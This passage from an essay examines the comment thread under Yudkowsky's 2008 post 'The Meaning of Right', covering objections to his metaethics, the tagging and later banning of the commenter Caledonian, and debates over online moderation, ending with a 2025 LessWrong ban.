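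An operational definition of "good" could fail in the same way, by giving the right answer in every case its author thought to check and a terrible one in some new situation. That is a strong reply to a demand for a short definition, but Yudkowsky still needed to provide a method, and at the end of the post he said that the deeper answers were beyond its scope. He had outlined a method, coherent extrapolated volition, but as Marcello's objection shows, he had not specified it well enough to guarantee an answer.

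### Later versions of the argument

People continued to discuss these questions after 2008. In January 2013 the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci responded to a new debate about morality on the site in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, although he regarded the Singularity and related ideas as "borderline pseudoscience". In May 2026, a LessWrong post about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, linked to *The Meaning of Right*.

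In late 2013 a LessWrong writer defended Yudkowsky with the same comparison that had helped Caledonian. The writer argued that mathematics and science have no universally compelling arguments either, so the lack of them should not threaten the objectivity of morality. Another reader was astonished and insisted that mathematics and science do have such arguments. A critic then suggested that the two sides meant different things by "universal", since people who call a proof universally compelling are not claiming that it would convince a madman or a pocket calculator.

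Another critic distinguished an argument that would *persuade* every mind from one that every mind would be *rationally committed* to accepting. This critic thought it trivial to deny that moral arguments of the first kind exist, as Caledonian had. The serious dispute is about the second kind. A mind with a special rule against one argument is no evidence in that dispute, because a mind can reject an argument it ought to accept.

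A more recent critic objected less to any particular argument than to Yudkowsky's confidence in his theory. This critic wrote that it was a bad plan to try to solve philosophical problems on a deadline and then build the answers into an AI, especially if most professional philosophers thought the answers were wrong. Someone replied by asking whether a person who considered academic philosophy a broken field should still defer to it. The critic's warning did not depend on the answer to that question, and it applied to anyone's attempt, not only Yudkowsky's.

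## Deleted comments and the ban

In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, readers argued about both morality and Caledonian's conduct. Partway through the thread, someone who could delete comments announced a new policy on Caledonian's comments. Nobody in the thread mentions the ban, which came later.

### The notice of July 2008

Yudkowsky published the post on July 29, 2008. The surviving copy omits the comments' dates but largely preserves their order, so the sequence of events is fairly clear.

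The episode began with two hostile comments from Caledonian. In the first, they wrote that reinventing the wheel at least produces a wheel, whereas Yudkowsky was reinventing the perpetual motion machine and repeating centuries of other people's mistakes. They complained about the lack of operational definitions and told him, "You should have been a theologian." In the second, they began with the argument about infinitely large sets, then wrote that Yudkowsky was unwilling to do the most basic work and had only made up names for vague ideas. They added that he should take a hard look at his "other motivations".

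Tags reading "THIS WOULD GET DELETED" enclose all of the first comment and the personal half of the second. An unsigned notice followed shortly afterwards: "for the future I'll just delete the content-free parts of Caledonian's posts". Its author gave the passages above as examples, and wrote that many readers seemed not to want an outright ban, but that the other comments on the blog were too good to let Caledonian "go on throwing up" there.

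The notice explains the odd wording of the tags. They marked what the new policy would remove from then on, but whoever added them left both passages in place, and both are still there. A reader called Lara copied the tags when she quoted the second passage, so they date from the original discussion.

Yudkowsky probably wrote the notice and added these tags. He wrote the post, he was answering other comments in the thread, and two readers who disliked the notice immediately went on to criticize him. But other people also ran the blog, and nobody in the thread says whose decision it was.

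Much further down, another comment by Caledonian contains tags reading "MISREPRESENTATION". They surround a clause in which Caledonian took Yudkowsky to mean that looking for convincing moral arguments was pointless, and the words "the standard alluded to" in the next paragraph. No notice explains these tags, but they have the same format as the earlier ones, so the same person probably added them. Their purpose was presumably to warn readers not to rely on Caledonian's account of Yudkowsky's views. Nothing suggests that they marked text for deletion.

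The notice is also evidence of an earlier dispute. Its author already knew that many readers opposed a ban, but nobody had mentioned one in this thread, so people had presumably discussed it under another post. There is no record of who complained first or whether anyone had warned Caledonian.

### Readers for and against

One reader responded to the notice by saying that Caledonian was the only person with the right idea about the blog. The reader expected to miss Caledonian because they had no energy to fight "this intellectual vomit" every day, and asked Yudkowsky how his theory explained the urge to keep watching a train wreck. The reply is mostly abuse, but it contains a serious point. Other doubters are glad to leave the arguing to a persistent critic, and they may fall silent if that critic goes.

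Lara gave a fuller defense, writing "Don't delete that!" of the passage about motivations. She argued that a blog about bias should consider the biases of "our beloved leader", since he might be clever enough to persuade all his readers to walk off a cliff. She said that enjoying the post had made her more suspicious, because it might only have confirmed what she already believed.

In a later comment she compared Yudkowsky to a neurosurgeon in Frank Vertosick's memoir who could leave a patient quadriplegic in the morning and spend the evening fretting about his golf. She was concerned about what power over life and death does to people. TGGP agreed that nobody could be trusted with the power of an advanced AI, and worried more about well-meaning designers than wicked ones.

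The commenter who backed deletion was almost certainly Nick Tarleton, because two people who later replied to other parts of the same comment addressed him by name. He told Lara that the passage was "a near-pure insult hinting at, but not giving, actual arguments". In response to her wider worry, he argued that building an AI gives its programmers no power until it is finished, so they have little opportunity to become corrupt while working on it. He added that a team of several programmers would reduce the risk of deliberate evil.

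Lara was right that Yudkowsky's motives were a fair subject. He hoped to build a machine that would affect everyone, and people asked to accept such a project have good reason to wonder about the person behind it. His motives have no bearing on whether his argument about possible minds is sound, which readers can check for themselves. Tarleton was right about the passage itself, because Caledonian named no suspect motive and offered no evidence of one. Lara's own comments made a much better case for scrutiny than the passage she was defending.

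The reader who had praised Caledonian's own blog did not discuss deletion, but wanted only people who responded to what others had said "rather than to straw men" to comment on Overcoming Bias. Years later, a LessWrong reader found Caledonian's complaint about definitions tiresome for a different reason, and asked whether "Operational definitions!" was "the entirety of this guy's philosophy".

### Possible reasons for removing comments

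The reason given in the notice for deletion was lack of content. In practice this meant personal insult, which fits the second passage well but the first less well, because Caledonian's complaint about definitions was a real criticism. An editor applying the stated rule carefully would have cut the remark about theology and kept the sentence about definitions.

The editor also didn't treat all insults alike. The reader who called the blog "intellectual vomit" was at least as rude as Caledonian, but that comment has no tags. This may be justified, since repeated insults from a regular commenter do more damage to a discussion than a stranger's first. But the notice's author had just accused Caledonian of "throwing up", which was itself impolite, and the reader was clearly responding with the same image.

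Caledonian was also accused of misstating an opponent's position. The "MISREPRESENTATION" tags were accurate, but Tarleton and another reader corrected the mistake without needing a tag. The word "misrepresentation" can suggest dishonesty, and the thread contains no good evidence of that. Caledonian had dropped the argument about infinite sets once readers corrected it, which people who argue in bad faith seldom do.

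Other commenters also misread Yudkowsky. One thought he planned an AI that would emulate his own mind. Yudkowsky denied it and added, "I am neither evil nor stupid." The commenter's remark has no tag, and Yudkowsky's reply was enough to correct it.

Tagging a misreading is better than deleting it, because readers can still compare Caledonian's words with Yudkowsky's. Deleting the tagged clause would also have made it hard to follow Caledonian's good point about having to discard all arguments, which the clause led up to. But an unsigned tag inside somebody else's sentence carries more authority than a reply, and if Yudkowsky added it, he was judging a dispute over what he had meant.

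There is little evidence that Caledonian commented too often in this thread. Four comments can be credited to them with reasonable confidence, in two pairs about thirty comments apart. Caledonian therefore stayed within the blog's limit of two of the ten latest comments, counting only this thread. The sidebar list covered the whole blog, so comments elsewhere could have put them over the limit.

*2 of 10 not 3 total*, a housekeeping notice on the blog, explained that the comment limit was meant to keep one person from dominating a thread and to let others respond. Anyone who reached the limit only had to "wait a bit" before commenting again, and quick one-line corrections could be exempt. Two readers thought the limit should apply to each thread separately, since three comments under three different posts do not dominate any of them. Another said it was unfair to people in distant time zones,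 who may comment while everybody else is asleep.

Little in the thread supports the suspicion most damaging to Yudkowsky, that Caledonian's real offense was disagreeing with him. Unknown wanted to stop Yudkowsky from programming an AI, Allan called his theory a kind of relativism, and Marcello found a serious gap in it, but none of their criticisms was tagged. An unsigned comment, possibly Caledonian's, called the post "A poor offering" and dismissed it as rhetoric with very little content. It attacked the post and not its author, and the editor left it alone. Caledonian's paragraph about infinite sets, which directly contradicted Yudkowsky, has no tags either.

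This evidence covers only the day or so when the editor was still leaving marked passages in place. If the editor later deleted passages outright, as announced in the notice, readers could not have checked whether those were equally empty. Lara could object to the July decision only because she could still read what the editor proposed to remove.

### The ban

The July notice is the last step in the dispute that can be reconstructed with confidence. Its author considered an outright ban but chose partial deletion, at least for the time being. Caledonian kept commenting in the same thread.

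The date and wording of the later ban are undocumented, as are who imposed it and why. Caledonian may well have kept insulting people after the July notice until Yudkowsky lost patience, but a new offense, a quarrel under another post, or a change of mind about partial deletion would fit the evidence equally well. This thread also contains no record of an appeal or a return.

Partial deletion would have been hard to keep up. Somebody had to read every comment by Caledonian, decide which sentences had content, cut the rest and then deal with readers like Lara who disagreed. A ban takes one decision, but it removes the good arguments along with the insults, which the July policy was meant to avoid.

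### Yudkowsky's case for moderation

In April 2009, almost nine months after the notice, Yudkowsky made a general case for moderation in a LessWrong post, *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. He argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins and the discussion gets a little worse. Some of the best members enjoy it less and drift away, making it worse still, and the newcomers the community wants see no reason to join. He thought a fool did more damage when he was just articulate enough that others felt obliged to reply, because he then dominated the conversation.

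He thought communities let this happen because their members fear censorship and instinctively resist giving anyone power over the group. He considered that fear misplaced on the internet, where people who dislike a moderator can easily leave. He had often run such forums himself, but he also claimed to support moderators who opposed him in a dispute.

LessWrong let readers vote on comments, so Yudkowsky wanted ordinary readers to share the work of moderating. Some hesitated to vote down a comment that seemed bad, in case they merely disliked its conclusion or its author. He was willing to bet that at least nine times out of ten the comment really was bad.

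The main objection is that the good comments a community deletes by mistake may mostly be criticisms of its central ideas, because people are most likely to mistake a good comment for a bad one when it contradicts something they all believe. Suppose a community deletes a hundred comments and ninety of them deserved it. Little is lost if the other ten are spread evenly over every subject. But if most of them challenged the community's central ideas, its members would see a cleaner discussion and couldn't easily notice that they were also seeing a weaker case against their views.

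Yudkowsky had written on Overcoming Bias about the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on conformity. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room, on his instructions, had given the same wrong answer. They went along with it about a third of the time, but far less often when just one other person answered correctly.

Insults drive away dissenters too, so the objection does not show that moderators should tolerate everything. It does favor judging a comment by how its author argues rather than by whether the argument seems foolish, because shared beliefs distort the second judgment. The July notice partly met that standard. Its author proposed to cut the abuse and keep the argument, but under the term "content-free", one person still decided what counted as an argument.

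An articulate critic like Caledonian could take up other readers' time. Under *The Meaning of Right*, four readers stopped to explain to Caledonian what Yudkowsky had meant. Their corrections also led to the discussion of whether the claim about possible minds was trivial, which was among the better exchanges in the thread. Deleting Caledonian's first misreading would have saved those readers some trouble, but that exchange would not have happened.

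LessWrong's moderators faced a similar choice in 2025, when they banned Said Achmiz, a prolific critic on the site. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* explains the decision at length and credits Achmiz with shaping the site's culture as much as almost anyone. Some users valued LessWrong because it forced them to get their arguments in order, while others found posting unrewarding because commenters tore apart details that their arguments did not depend on. In the comments, a moderator pointed to Achmiz's general conduct and years of earlier warnings, and denied that one famous quarrel had decided the matter. A friend replied in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, praising Achmiz's rare ability to recognize what he did not understand. The July 2008 notice about Caledonian was much shorter, at three sentences, though Caledonian's readers would have recognized the complaint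 about side issues.
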